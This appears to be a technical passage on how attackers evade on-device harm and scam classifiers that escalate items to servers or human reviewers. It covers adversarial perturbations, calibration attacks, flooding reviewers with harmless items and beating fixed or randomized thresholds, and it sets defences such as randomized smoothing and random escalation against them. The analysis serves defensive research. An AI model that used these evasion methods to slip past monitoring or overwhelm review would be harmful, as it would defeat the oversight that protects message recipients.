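Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) caution in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI, that access to a model does not by itself make the whole system exploitable. One reason is that users normally control the inputs to the models on their phones. This hinders attacks on an app that analyses the user's own photographs, but not on one that screens incoming messages, because the attacker writes those.

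### How small changes add up

A linear classifier works like the message classifier's last layer on its own, with the logit as a weighted sum of the inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this case to explain how tiny changes can have a large combined effect. If an attacker can change each of *n* inputs by at most *ε*, and the average absolute weight is *m*, the logit can fall by up to

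*ε* × *m* × *n*

Consider an image with 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a maximum change of 0.03 per pixel. The logit can fall by up to 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3. The fall is smaller if some pixels are too close to 0 or 1 to change by the full amount. An image that scored 0.95 had a logit of 2.94. A fall of 3 lowers the logit to −0.06 and the score to about 0.49. With the message app's thresholds, the image would move from human review to a server check. To get the score below 0.2, the attacker would have to change each pixel by about 0.043.

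Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and each pixel randomly rises or falls by 0.03, the logit typically moves by only about 0.03, a hundredth of the maximum. A classifier can therefore be robust to camera noise and still be easy to evade.

An attacker who can lower an item's logit by up to 3 can push any item with an original logit below 1.61 (a score of about 0.83) under the threshold of 0.2. In the running example, the miss rate at this threshold would rise from 5.6% to 66% if attackers lowered the logit of every harmful item by 3.

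Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The formula is exact for linear classifiers but only suggestive for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the linear explanation for such attacks. The formula therefore does not limit how far a deep network's logit can fall.

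### Why recalibration does not help

Temperature scaling reduces the fall in the logit and the distance to the threshold by the same factor. With a temperature of 1.5, the image's original logit becomes 1.96 and the maximum fall becomes 2. To select the same images as before, the threshold must move from 0.2 to 0.28, a logit of −0.92. The attacker now needs a fall of 2.89 instead of 4.33, but this takes the same changes to the pixels.

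If the developer keeps the threshold at 0.2 after scaling, evasion becomes harder, but the app escalates more harmless items. Lowering the threshold to 0.11 without scaling would have the same result.

Conformal thresholds also fail when senders choose their inputs, because those inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set. In the linear example, a threshold set for a 1% miss rate would miss 37% of harmful items if attackers lowered every logit by 3. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out that coverage can fall to zero under attack.

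Calibrating on attacked examples can restore much of the coverage, but it can also make the system escalate nearly every question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested a system that answers multiple-choice questions or escalates them. When an adversary put pressure on selected questions, coverage in the targeted group fell to 47.4%. Recalibrating on questions under pressure raised it to 83.9%, but the system then handled only 3.6% of questions without escalation, compared with 44.6% before the attack. The developer also has to know in advance what the attack will look like.

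Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that calibrating on examples attacked at a suitable strength can keep coverage close to its target across a range of attack strengths. This helps if the developer can predict that range, but not against a scammer who replaces the whole message.

### Why attackers want a margin

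*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. Such a change usually leaves the score just below the threshold. Biggio and colleagues note that slightly adjusting the threshold would defeat this attack, so an attacker does better to lower the score as far as possible.

Differences between devices give an attacker another reason to seek a wide margin below the threshold. Suppose a scammer gets a message to a logit of −1.40 on their own phone, only 0.01 below the app's threshold. If the message's logits on other types of phone vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 49% of those types will escalate it. With a margin of 0.5, only about 5% will, and with a margin of 1, almost none. A random threshold would also give the scammer a reason to seek a wider margin.

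Quantization may make it harder for an attacker to find a low-scoring version of an input, but such versions can still exist. Deng and colleagues compared 20 models with their quantized counterparts and found that attacks generally succeeded 5% to 10% less often on the quantized models, though the most effective attack lost only 1% to 2%. They attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which rounding hides the slopes that guide an attacker's search.

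*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from tests on 8-bit image classifiers. The researchers used an approximate copy of one classifier to reduce the original's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, changing each pixel by no more than about 0.03. This attack did not require the original's weights, and the copy agreed with the original on only about five in six predictions. The best attack that worked directly from the original's confidence scores reduced accuracy by only 19.7 percentage points.

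Larger changes to an image can cause errors in many versions of a model. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that patches added to images still caused errors across bit widths and network architectures. A sender who doesn't need to hide the patch could therefore prepare one image for many types of phone.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

An attacker can undermine a threshold without changing the classifier's predicted label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) altered images so that classifiers became less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. The predicted labels did not change, so accuracy stayed the same.

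Before the attack, EfficientNetB0, an image classifier with 77.7% accuracy, had an error rate of 6.9% among the predictions that a confidence threshold would accept, averaged over all possible thresholds. An attacker who changed each pixel by at most 0.005 raised this average to 18.5% without the model's weights and to 55.3% with them. The worst possible average at that accuracy is about 55.8%, which would occur if every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one. An attacker without the weights of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, raised its average from 9.0% to 31.8% with changes of up to 0.05.

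A similar attack on the message app could lower a score from 0.3 to 0.1 without crossing the usual cutoff of 0.5, so it would be as hard to notice from the app's accuracy as the effects of quantization. But a scammer has no reason to preserve the predicted label and can also try to lower a score from 0.95 to 0.1.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, reduced the average confidence of a ResNet classifier from 91.6% to 46.5% without changing its accuracy. The attack did not use the weights and needed about 43 queries to the model for a typical image. It was also harder to detect than ordinary attacks, with the AUROC of three existing detection methods falling from 0.90–1.00 to 0.54–0.90. They also tested a range of recalibration methods and defences, and found that significant limitations remained.

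For ResNet predictions with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten percentage points took a median of about six queries, while raising it by up to ten took 31. Much of this difference may arise because confidence is a nonlinear function of the logit. In a two-class model, going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the logit by 0.8, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it by 2.4. The result is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would find it easier to hide a harmful item than to make a harmless one look dangerous.

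### Tests on models from real apps

Deng and colleagues extracted 245 distinct models from Android apps and tried to make them misclassify images. Existing attacks worked directly on only 16, or 6.53%. Attacks the researchers adapted to each app succeeded on 116, or 47.35%.

The initial figure is low mostly because of the work needed to run the attacks. Only 21 models were ready to test without adaptation, and the attacks succeeded on 16 of those. Overall, the researchers succeeded on about half of the 204 models whose weights they could use, and on 13 of the 41 whose weights they could not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of having the weights.

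Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, compared attacks using a model's own weights with attacks prepared on a similar model. They tested nine image classifiers and measured each change as the distance between the original and altered images. The success rates for five of the classifiers were:

| Task | With weights, distance 0.01 | With weights, distance 0.1 | With weights, distance 1 | Similar model, distance 1 |
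|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language | 0.6% | 31.1% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Plant disease | 0.8% | 14.8% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 53.8% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| General objects | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 10.2% |

When attackers had the weights, their success rate at the smallest distance ranged from under 1% to 89%, depending on the classifier. At the largest distance, it was at least 96% for all nine classifiers. Larger admissible sets usually contained a version that fooled the classifier, but the search often found none in the smallest sets.

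These rates count any wrong answer as a success. When Zhou and colleagues required a particular wrong answer, the success rate on general objects at the smallest distance fell from 89.0% to 4.0%. An attacker who wants to avoid escalation also needs a particular result, a low harm score, although a two-class classifier has only one possible wrong answer.

The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes further tests of commercial apps. One found potential vulnerabilities in 47% of the apps it examined. In another, attacks that did not use the models' weights had an average success rate of 66.6% across ten apps. The first figure is a percentage of apps and the second is a percentage of attempts, so the higher second figure doesn't mean that attacks without the weights work better.

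None of these app tests measured how often an attacker can get below a low escalation threshold. An attacker can make a two-class harm classifier give the wrong answer by getting the score below 0.5, but has to get it below 0.2 to evade the message app. The reported success rates could therefore overstate how often attackers would evade escalation. They could also understate it, because most of the tests allowed only small changes to a given image, and many real attackers have more freedom.

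### Text has fewer possible changes

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but has to change text by whole characters or words. Suppose a scam message scores 0.95 and has 20 words with acceptable substitutes, and each replacement lowers the logit by 0.1. If these effects add up, replacing all 20 lowers the logit by 2 and the score to 0.72, still well above the threshold.

In most modern classifiers, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so the attacker may have to try combinations. One substitute for each of 20 words gives about a million versions of the text, and an attacker with the weights could score them all and find the lowest. Five substitutes for each word give about 3.7 quadrillion, so the attacker would have to search selectively and could miss the lowest score.

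The altered text also has to keep its meaning. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists this as one of four conditions for realistic changes to text. The new version should also introduce no grammatical errors, share enough characters with the original, and not look suspicious in context.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found that people who judged the output of one text attack were, on average, unsure whether it had kept the original meaning. When the researchers tightened the requirements on meaning and grammar, people agreed that the meaning was intact, but the attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of three datasets.

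Some published success rates may therefore include texts that no longer do what the attacker wants. Automatic checks don't fully solve this problem. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, warns that its similarity measure can overestimate how well very short texts keep their meaning.

Scam detection may still be unsafe despite the large drop in success, because a scam can work with grammatical errors and doesn't have to resemble any earlier message. The scammer in the earlier example, who wrote 300 messages and picked the one with the lowest score, would meet every condition that matters for a scam without substituting any words.

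### Flooding reviewers with harmless items

An attacker can also try to get harmless items escalated, so that reviewers have less time for harmful ones. This is possible for an item if the highest score in its admissible set is at or above the threshold. Deng and colleagues made the detector for images unsuitable for work flag a harmless picture of a dog by changing each pixel by at most 0.14.

Suppose the message app's human reviewers can check 1,000 messages a day and normally receive 800, of which 300 are harmful. An attacker adds 7,200 harmless messages that score above 0.8. If the reviewers pick messages at random, they review one in eight, including about 38 of the 300 harmful ones. The classifier's miss rate hasn't changed, but about 262 harmful messages go unreviewed.

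Raising the human-review threshold may not help, because an attacker with the weights can aim for a higher score. Harmful messages that score between the old and new thresholds would also no longer get human review. A cascade that escalates low-confidence predictions has a similar weakness, because an attacker can lower the small model's confidence to send unnecessary work to the larger model.

The message app is especially exposed because its highest-scoring messages go straight to human reviewers. If they went to the server model first and it cleared 95% of the attacker's messages, only 360 of the 7,200 would reach the reviewers. If the server model also passed on all of the usual 800, the reviewers would have 1,160 messages and could check 86% of them. The benefit would be smaller if messages that fool the small model often fool the server model too.

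## Certified margins and randomized escalation

An attacker can evade a fixed threshold whenever some admissible version of an item scores below it. A developer can try to prove that limited changes never lower the score below the threshold. Alternatively, the developer can escalate some items at random, so that a low score no longer guarantees that an item avoids a check.

### Averaging scores over noisy copies

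Randomized smoothing replaces an image's score with the average score of many copies, each with different random noise added to its pixels. If an attacker changes the image by much less than the noise does, the noisy copies look much the same. Their average score therefore cannot move far, even if the score of a single copy can jump.

Let *s̄*(*x*) be the average score when the noise in each pixel value is normal with standard deviation σ. Measure the attacker's change by its length *ε*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The bound applies to a transformed score, Φ⁻¹(*s̄*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal function Φ used earlier for quantization noise. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.2 into −0.84 and 0.8 into 0.84. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain, a change of length *ε* moves the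 transformed score by at most *ε*/σ. The altered image *x*′ therefore has a smoothed score of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*s̄*(*x*)) − *ε*/σ)

With a σ of 0.5 and a change of length 0.25, the transformed score can fall by up to 0.5. An image with a smoothed score of 0.30 could then drop to 0.15, below the message app's threshold of 0.2, but an image that starts at 0.37 or higher would stay above the threshold. For a threshold *t*, the certified margin is σ × (Φ⁻¹(*s̄*) − Φ⁻¹(*t*)), so an image with a smoothed score of 0.8 stays at or above 0.2 after any change of length up to 0.84.

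The proof is based on the worst-case classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of an image's noisy copies and nothing else is known about it. Among all classifiers that fit this description, an attacker's change does the most damage to one whose decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the change. That classifier's share of flagged copies falls exactly to the bound above, so no other classifier's share can fall below it. The same argument shows that the margin cannot be larger, because for every change beyond it, some classifier with the same flagging rate would give the attacker the result they want.

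Because the argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, it also covers quantized, pruned and distilled models, provided the developer smooths the compressed model itself. But the model has to recognize noisy images, which costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, with a different noise level for some lengths:

| Length of change | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy certified against the change |
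|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These lengths are small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a length of 1 can change 100 values by 0.1 each. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing every one by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a length of 1.5. A change of 0.05 per value, the limit in one of the attacks on MobileNetV2 described earlier, can have a length of 19.

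### Shifting the conformal threshold

Robust conformal prediction accounts for the bound when setting the threshold. The developer computes the usual conformal threshold from the transformed smoothed scores of unaltered harmful images, then lowers it by *ε*/σ. A harmful image that reached the original threshold will still reach the lower one after any change of length up to *ε*, so the miss rate stays within its target. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) adds *ε*/σ instead, because its scores measure how poorly a label fits.

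The lower threshold also catches more harmless images. Suppose the transformed scores of harmful images average 1 and those of harmless images average −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a 1% miss rate, the developer needs these thresholds:

| *ε*/σ | Threshold on transformed score | Equivalent smoothed score | Harmless images escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.33 | 0.092 | 25% |
| 0.5 | −1.83 | 0.034 | 43% |
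| 1 | −2.33 | 0.010 | 63% |
| 2 | −3.33 | 0.0004 | 91% |

More noise would reduce *ε*/σ, but it would also make harmful and harmless images harder to tell apart.

Yan and colleagues found a gap in the original guarantee, which Gendler and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A device cannot average over every possible noise pattern. It averages a finite number of copies, *N*, and the original proof ignored the resulting error. The corrected method uses the finite average as the score and allows for an error of

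*b* = √(−ln(*β*) / (2*N*))

both before and after the attacker's change. Each allowance fails with a probability of at most *β*, so the developer also lowers the target miss rate by 2*β*.

This correction can add many escalations when the threshold is low. With a *β* of 0.001, *b* is 0.019 for 10,000 copies and 0.12 for 256. For a threshold of 0.2 and an *ε*/σ of 0.5, the shifted threshold would be 0.09 with exact averages. With 10,000 copies it is 0.06, and with 256 copies it is below zero, so the app would have to escalate everything. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the corrected method on its own similarly produced sets that contained every label.

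They shrank the sets by a factor of up to 4.36 on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on ImageNet by changing the model's scores before averaging them. One of their two techniques applies an increasing function that spreads out the scores near the threshold, so that a shift of a given size adds fewer labels to the set. This function acts before the averaging, so it can change how the averages rank, unlike recalibration with an increasing function, which could not improve the trade-off between misses and escalations.

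### The cost on a phone

Early versions of robust conformal prediction needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to about 150 for CIFAR-10. The method records only whether each copy's score reaches a cut-off, which allows a tighter estimate from fewer copies. It also computes one certificate for the whole procedure instead of one for every image.

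If a phone takes 20 milliseconds to score an image, scoring 150 copies takes three seconds and scoring 10,000 takes more than three minutes. Even three seconds per image would be slow for an app that screens every incoming picture, and scoring 150 copies would use 150 times the energy.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, remove nearly all of this cost. Their method adds noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then scores only that copy. It certifies the miss rate of the whole procedure instead of each image's score. If unaltered images have a miss rate of *α*′, images altered by a change of length up to *ε* have a miss rate of at most

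Φ(Φ⁻¹(*α*′) + *ε*/σ)

The developer chooses an *α*′ low enough to keep this bound at the target. With a 1% target, an *ε*/σ of 0.5 requires an *α*′ of 0.24% and about 425 harmful calibration images instead of 99. An *ε*/σ of 1 requires an *α*′ of 0.044% and about 2,270 images, and an *ε*/σ of 2 requires about 130,000.

Zargarbashi and colleagues timed a large image classifier with a denoising model in front of it on an H100 data-centre graphics processor. Scoring 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds with one noisy copy of each image and 71 minutes with 128. On ImageNet, one copy gave prediction sets about as small as the earlier method did with 64 to 128, though the earlier method does better with many more.

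The sets were still large. For a ResNet classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, and a coverage target of 90%, the results were:

| Length of change (radius) | Average labels per set | Sets with five labels or fewer | Coverage of unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 43% | 92.1% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 29% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 98.5 | 16% | 98.9% |
| 0.75 | 275.2 | 6% | 99.8% |
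| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

At a radius of 0.75, the average set contained more than a quarter of all labels. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, that radius covers changing every pixel value by only half the smallest step in an image file. At a radius of 1, the method returned every label for every image, which for a harm classifier would mean escalating everything. A two-class task may tolerate larger radii than one with 1,000 labels, so developers would need to repeat the measurement on their own classifier.

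Using one copy also makes the result more random. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the size of an image's set varied much more across noise patterns with one copy than with 150. In the message app, the same borderline picture might go to the server from one phone and stay on another.

### Changes outside the certified radius

A certificate doesn't cover changes beyond its radius, and many useful attacks are far beyond it. Cropping a picture or moving its contents a few pixels sideways usually produces a change with a length much greater than 1, even though the change may not matter to a viewer.

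Text needs a different kind of noise, because adding 0.1 to a word has no meaning. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also cover inputs made of zeros and ones, where the noise flips some entries and the certificate holds up to a set number of additions and deletions. If each entry records whether a message contains a certain word, the certificate could cover a scammer who adds two words and deletes one, but it would not cover a scammer who writes 300 different messages and sends the one with the lowest score. For scam messages, certified margins therefore cover only a small part of the admissible set. They are better suited to cases where the attacker has to keep a particular file almost unchanged.

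### Adversarial training for confidence

Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. It provides no certificate, but the finished model needs only one pass per item.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested whether adversarial training also makes a model's confidence harder to manipulate. They used 23 adversarially trained image classifiers, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet, and 8,000 images from each dataset. For each image, they searched for the most and least certain outputs an attacker could produce by changing each pixel value by at most 0.031 on CIFAR-10 or 0.016 on ImageNet. They call the gap in uncertainty between these two outputs the uncertainty span, and conclude that adversarial training narrows it.

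Their theory predicts a side effect that matters for thresholds. If *p* is the true chance of harm and an attacker can move the score by *β* in either direction, the best score for the model to learn is

*s* = *p* + *β* × (1 − 2*p*)

With a *β* of 0.1, the formula is the same as for reviewers who mislabel 10% of messages, so the app again escalates more items than its operator intended. This extra caution gives some protection against attackers, who can lower the score of an item with a 30% chance of harm from 0.34 to no less than 0.24. Refitting the temperature on clean data would remove the extra caution unless the developer also moved the threshold.

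Lower confidence protects a model against evasion only if training also reduces how far an attacker can move the logit. Temperature scaling lowers confidence, but it makes evasion no harder once the threshold moves with the scores. Ledda and colleagues argue that a less confident model is harder to push into high confidence because it starts further away, and this part of their argument is weaker than their experiments.

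Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several adversarial training methods made models more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their errors as uncertain. This is compatible with a narrower uncertainty span, because a model whose confidence varies little can still be most confident about the items it gets wrong. Such a model could worsen a cascade that escalates uncertain predictions.

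Their alternative, Evidential Adversarial Training, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class. The method adds 1 to each amount, then divides each resulting value by their sum to get probabilities. Evidence of 7 for "harmless" and 1 for "harmful" becomes 8 and 2, so the harm score is 0.2. Evidence of 79 and 19 becomes 80 and 20, which gives the same score with ten times as much support. During training, an attacker searches for the small change to the image that most distorts the logarithms of these values, and the model learns to keep them steady.

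If an attack changes no logarithm by more than *ρ*, every probability changes by a factor of at most e<sup>2*ρ*</sup>. With a *ρ* of 0.1, a score of 0.30 cannot fall below 0.25. With a *ρ* of 0.3, the lower bound is 0.16, so it no longer rules out a fall below a threshold of 0.2. Training keeps *ρ* small only for the attacks used in training, so a stronger search might still find a larger change. On CIFAR-10, Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and error ranking than earlier methods achieved, with results averaged over clean and attacked images and over four ways of augmenting the training data.

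### Mixing thresholds

If the app picks its threshold at random for each message, an attacker who knows every possible threshold still doesn't know which one will apply. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker gives up to get a lower score.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model the problem as a game. The attacker chooses among attacks with different rewards and pays a fixed penalty *c*<sub>d</sub> if the defender detects the attack. The defender gains from detection but pays for false alarms. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward, and in most cases should choose among them at random. Above the lowest threshold in the mix, the probability of setting the threshold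 at reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is

(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) / *c*<sub>d</sub>

where *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the next lower reward. Moving up one step earns the attacker *r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub> more but raises the expected penalty by the same amount, so the attacker has nothing to gain from it.

These thresholds apply to rewards, not scores. They carry over to the message app if more persuasive scams also have higher harm scores, so that a scammer pays for a lower score with a weaker message. Suppose a scam has four versions and getting caught costs the scammer 10 units:

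| Harm score | Reward | Chance that the threshold is here | Chance of escalation | Reward minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 40% | 60% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 40% | 100% | 4 |

The scammer can earn at most 4 units. Suppose also that 5% of harmless messages score 0.15, 2% score 0.40, 1% score 0.80 and the rest score 0.05. The mixture escalates 3.2% of harmless messages on average. A fixed threshold of 0.40 would escalate 3%, but the scammer could send the version that scores 0.15 and earn 6 units. A fixed threshold of 0.15 would limit the scammer to 4 units but escalate 8% of harmless messages.

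In equilibrium the scammer randomizes too. If 1% of messages are scams and each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, the scammer sends the versions that score 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80 about 50%, 20% and 31% of the time. The first two shares are proportional to the number of harmless messages with those scores. With this mix, the app's expected loss is the same at all three of its thresholds.

In the model, the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This assumption fits an app that displays a message while the server checks it and later closes the sender's account, but not a filter that blocks the message before anyone reads it, as Dritsoula and colleagues note for spam. If blocking were the scammer's only loss, the app would have to escalate the version worth 6 at least two-thirds of the time, and the version worth 14 at least six times in seven, to make them no more attractive than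 the version worth 2.

Mixing thresholds fails when the attacker can lower a message's score without lowering its reward. If all four versions were worth 14, the scammer would send the one that scores 0.05, which is below every threshold in the mixture, and would never face a check. The formula gives the same result because it calculates probabilities from differences between rewards, and here there are none. Adding lower thresholds helps only until the scammer finds a message that scores below those too.

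### Mixing classifiers

A developer can also choose between classifiers at random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that suits escalation. All harmful items are at position 0 on a line, and harmless items are at −1 and +1. An attacker can move any item by up to 1. One classifier flags everything to the right of −0.5, and the other flags everything to the left of 0.5.

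The attacker can evade either classifier alone by moving every harmful item past its boundary. If the app tosses a coin to choose the classifier, a harmful item at −1 evades one but not the other, so half of the harmful items get caught. The overall error rate under attack, which also counts harmless items that the attacker moves to 0, falls from 100% to 75%. The coin toss helps only if no position evades both classifiers, so it makes no difference against a scammer who can find a message that scores low on both.

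Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove a more general result. For any deterministic classifier, they construct a mixture of two classifiers that has a lower worst-case loss. It combines the original with a classifier that responds as well as possible to the best attack on the original. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The attacker can change each input only by a limited distance.
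- The attacker pays a small penalty, either for each input changed or for the size of the changes.
- The attacker knows the mixture but not the outcome of the draw, and does not randomize.

Under the same penalties, they show that no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, because whenever one side settles on a strategy, the other can improve its own. Without a penalty, a stable pair can exist. In their example, the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, even where that achieves nothing, and the defender cannot improve on the original classifier. Meunier and colleagues later allowed both sides to randomize and showed that the game then always has at least an approximate equilibrium, even without the penalty.

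In Pinot and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained classifier correctly labeled 42% of CIFAR-10 images under a strong attack, while the mixture correctly labeled 55%. The attack targeted the average of the mixture's two classifiers. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%. The method has no certificate, and Pinot and colleagues warn that better attacks may exist. A phone would also need to store both classifiers. The theorem does not cover a scammer who can replace the whole message.

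### Random escalation below the threshold

The app can also escalate a fixed share *q* of the messages below the threshold, whatever their scores. This amounts to setting the threshold to zero with probability *q*, so no message can score low enough to be safe. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages gets a check is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Messages sent | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 5% |
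|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a random escalation rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 scams has a 63% chance of facing at least one check, while someone who sends one carefully chosen scam has a 1% chance. Random escalation can therefore make bulk fraud risky, but it does little about fraud that targets one person.

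Checks deter scammers only if being caught has consequences. At a 1% escalation rate, the chance of catching someone who sends 100 scams falls from 63% with a perfect server to 55% with one that recognizes 80% of the scams it receives. Even if the second server blocks every copy after the first catch, the campaign reaches an average of 124 people before then. If the only penalty is losing an account, the scammer compares the price of an account with what its messages earn. With a perfect server, an account sends an average of 99 messages before one is caught. If each earns 0.1 units, the account brings in about 10 units, so losing an account that costs 5 will not stop the scammer. A scammer who uses a new account for every message faces only a 1% risk each time.

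Randomized escalation reduces each user's privacy only modestly, but it exposes many messages in total. If a million users each receive 30 messages a day and nearly all score below the threshold, randomly escalating 1% of those messages sends about 300,000 a day to the server, or about one every three days for each user. The escalated messages can also serve as an audit sample for measuring the miss rate.

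### Keeping the draw out of the attacker's control

Random escalation works only if the attacker can neither predict the draw nor repeat it until the message escapes escalation. Suppose the app computes the draw from the message text, using a formula stored in the app. A scammer who has extracted the formula can run it before sending. If the message would be escalated, the scammer can add a comma to get a new draw, which avoids escalation 99% of the time.

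Smoothing has the same weakness. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that their guarantee for altered inputs holds on average over random noise, and that an adversary can break it if the noise is fixed. An app that shipped with one stored noise pattern would be a deterministic classifier, so an attacker could search for inputs that fool it.

For incoming messages, the recipient's phone can make the draw after the message arrives, using randomness that the sender never sees. This doesn't work when the attacker controls the phone that runs the check, as when an app screens photographs before upload, because a modified app could ignore the draw or repeat it. The server then has to make the draw, and the phone must commit to a particular photograph before the server announces the result. The phone could do this by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of every photograph and handing over the matching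 file whenever the server asks. The recipient's phone would also need to compare the fingerprint with the photograph it receives, or the sender could submit one photograph for checking and deliver another.

Repeated attempts are a further problem for mixed thresholds and smoothed scores. If a message has a 60% chance of escalation each time, five copies to the same person give a 92% chance that at least one avoids escalation. The app can prevent this by reusing one secret random draw for all near-identical messages to the same recipient. It should still make separate draws for different recipients, because separate draws expose a bulk sender.

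### What a separate server model adds

A server model has two advantages over the model on the phone. It can be much larger, and the attacker does not have its weights. But if it sees only escalated items, it can't catch a message that stays on the phone. The chance of catching a harmful message is

P(escalated) × P(server recognizes it, given escalation)

The first factor is 1 for a scam that scores above the threshold, so a better server model directly improves the result. The factor is only *q* for a scam that the attacker has pushed below the threshold. If *q* is 1%, a server model that recognizes 95% of such scams catches 0.95% of them, and a perfect one catches 1%. The jailbreak detector that Majhi and colleagues tested missed most new attacks for the same reason, even though no attacker was searching for low scores.

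The server model can still make random escalation more useful. Once it detects one scam, the operator can block the sender, warn people who already received a copy, and add the message to the training data for the phone's next model. None of this helps the victim of a scam sent only once. To catch half of these single-message scams with a server model that detects 95% of them, the app would need to escalate about 53% of all messages below the threshold.
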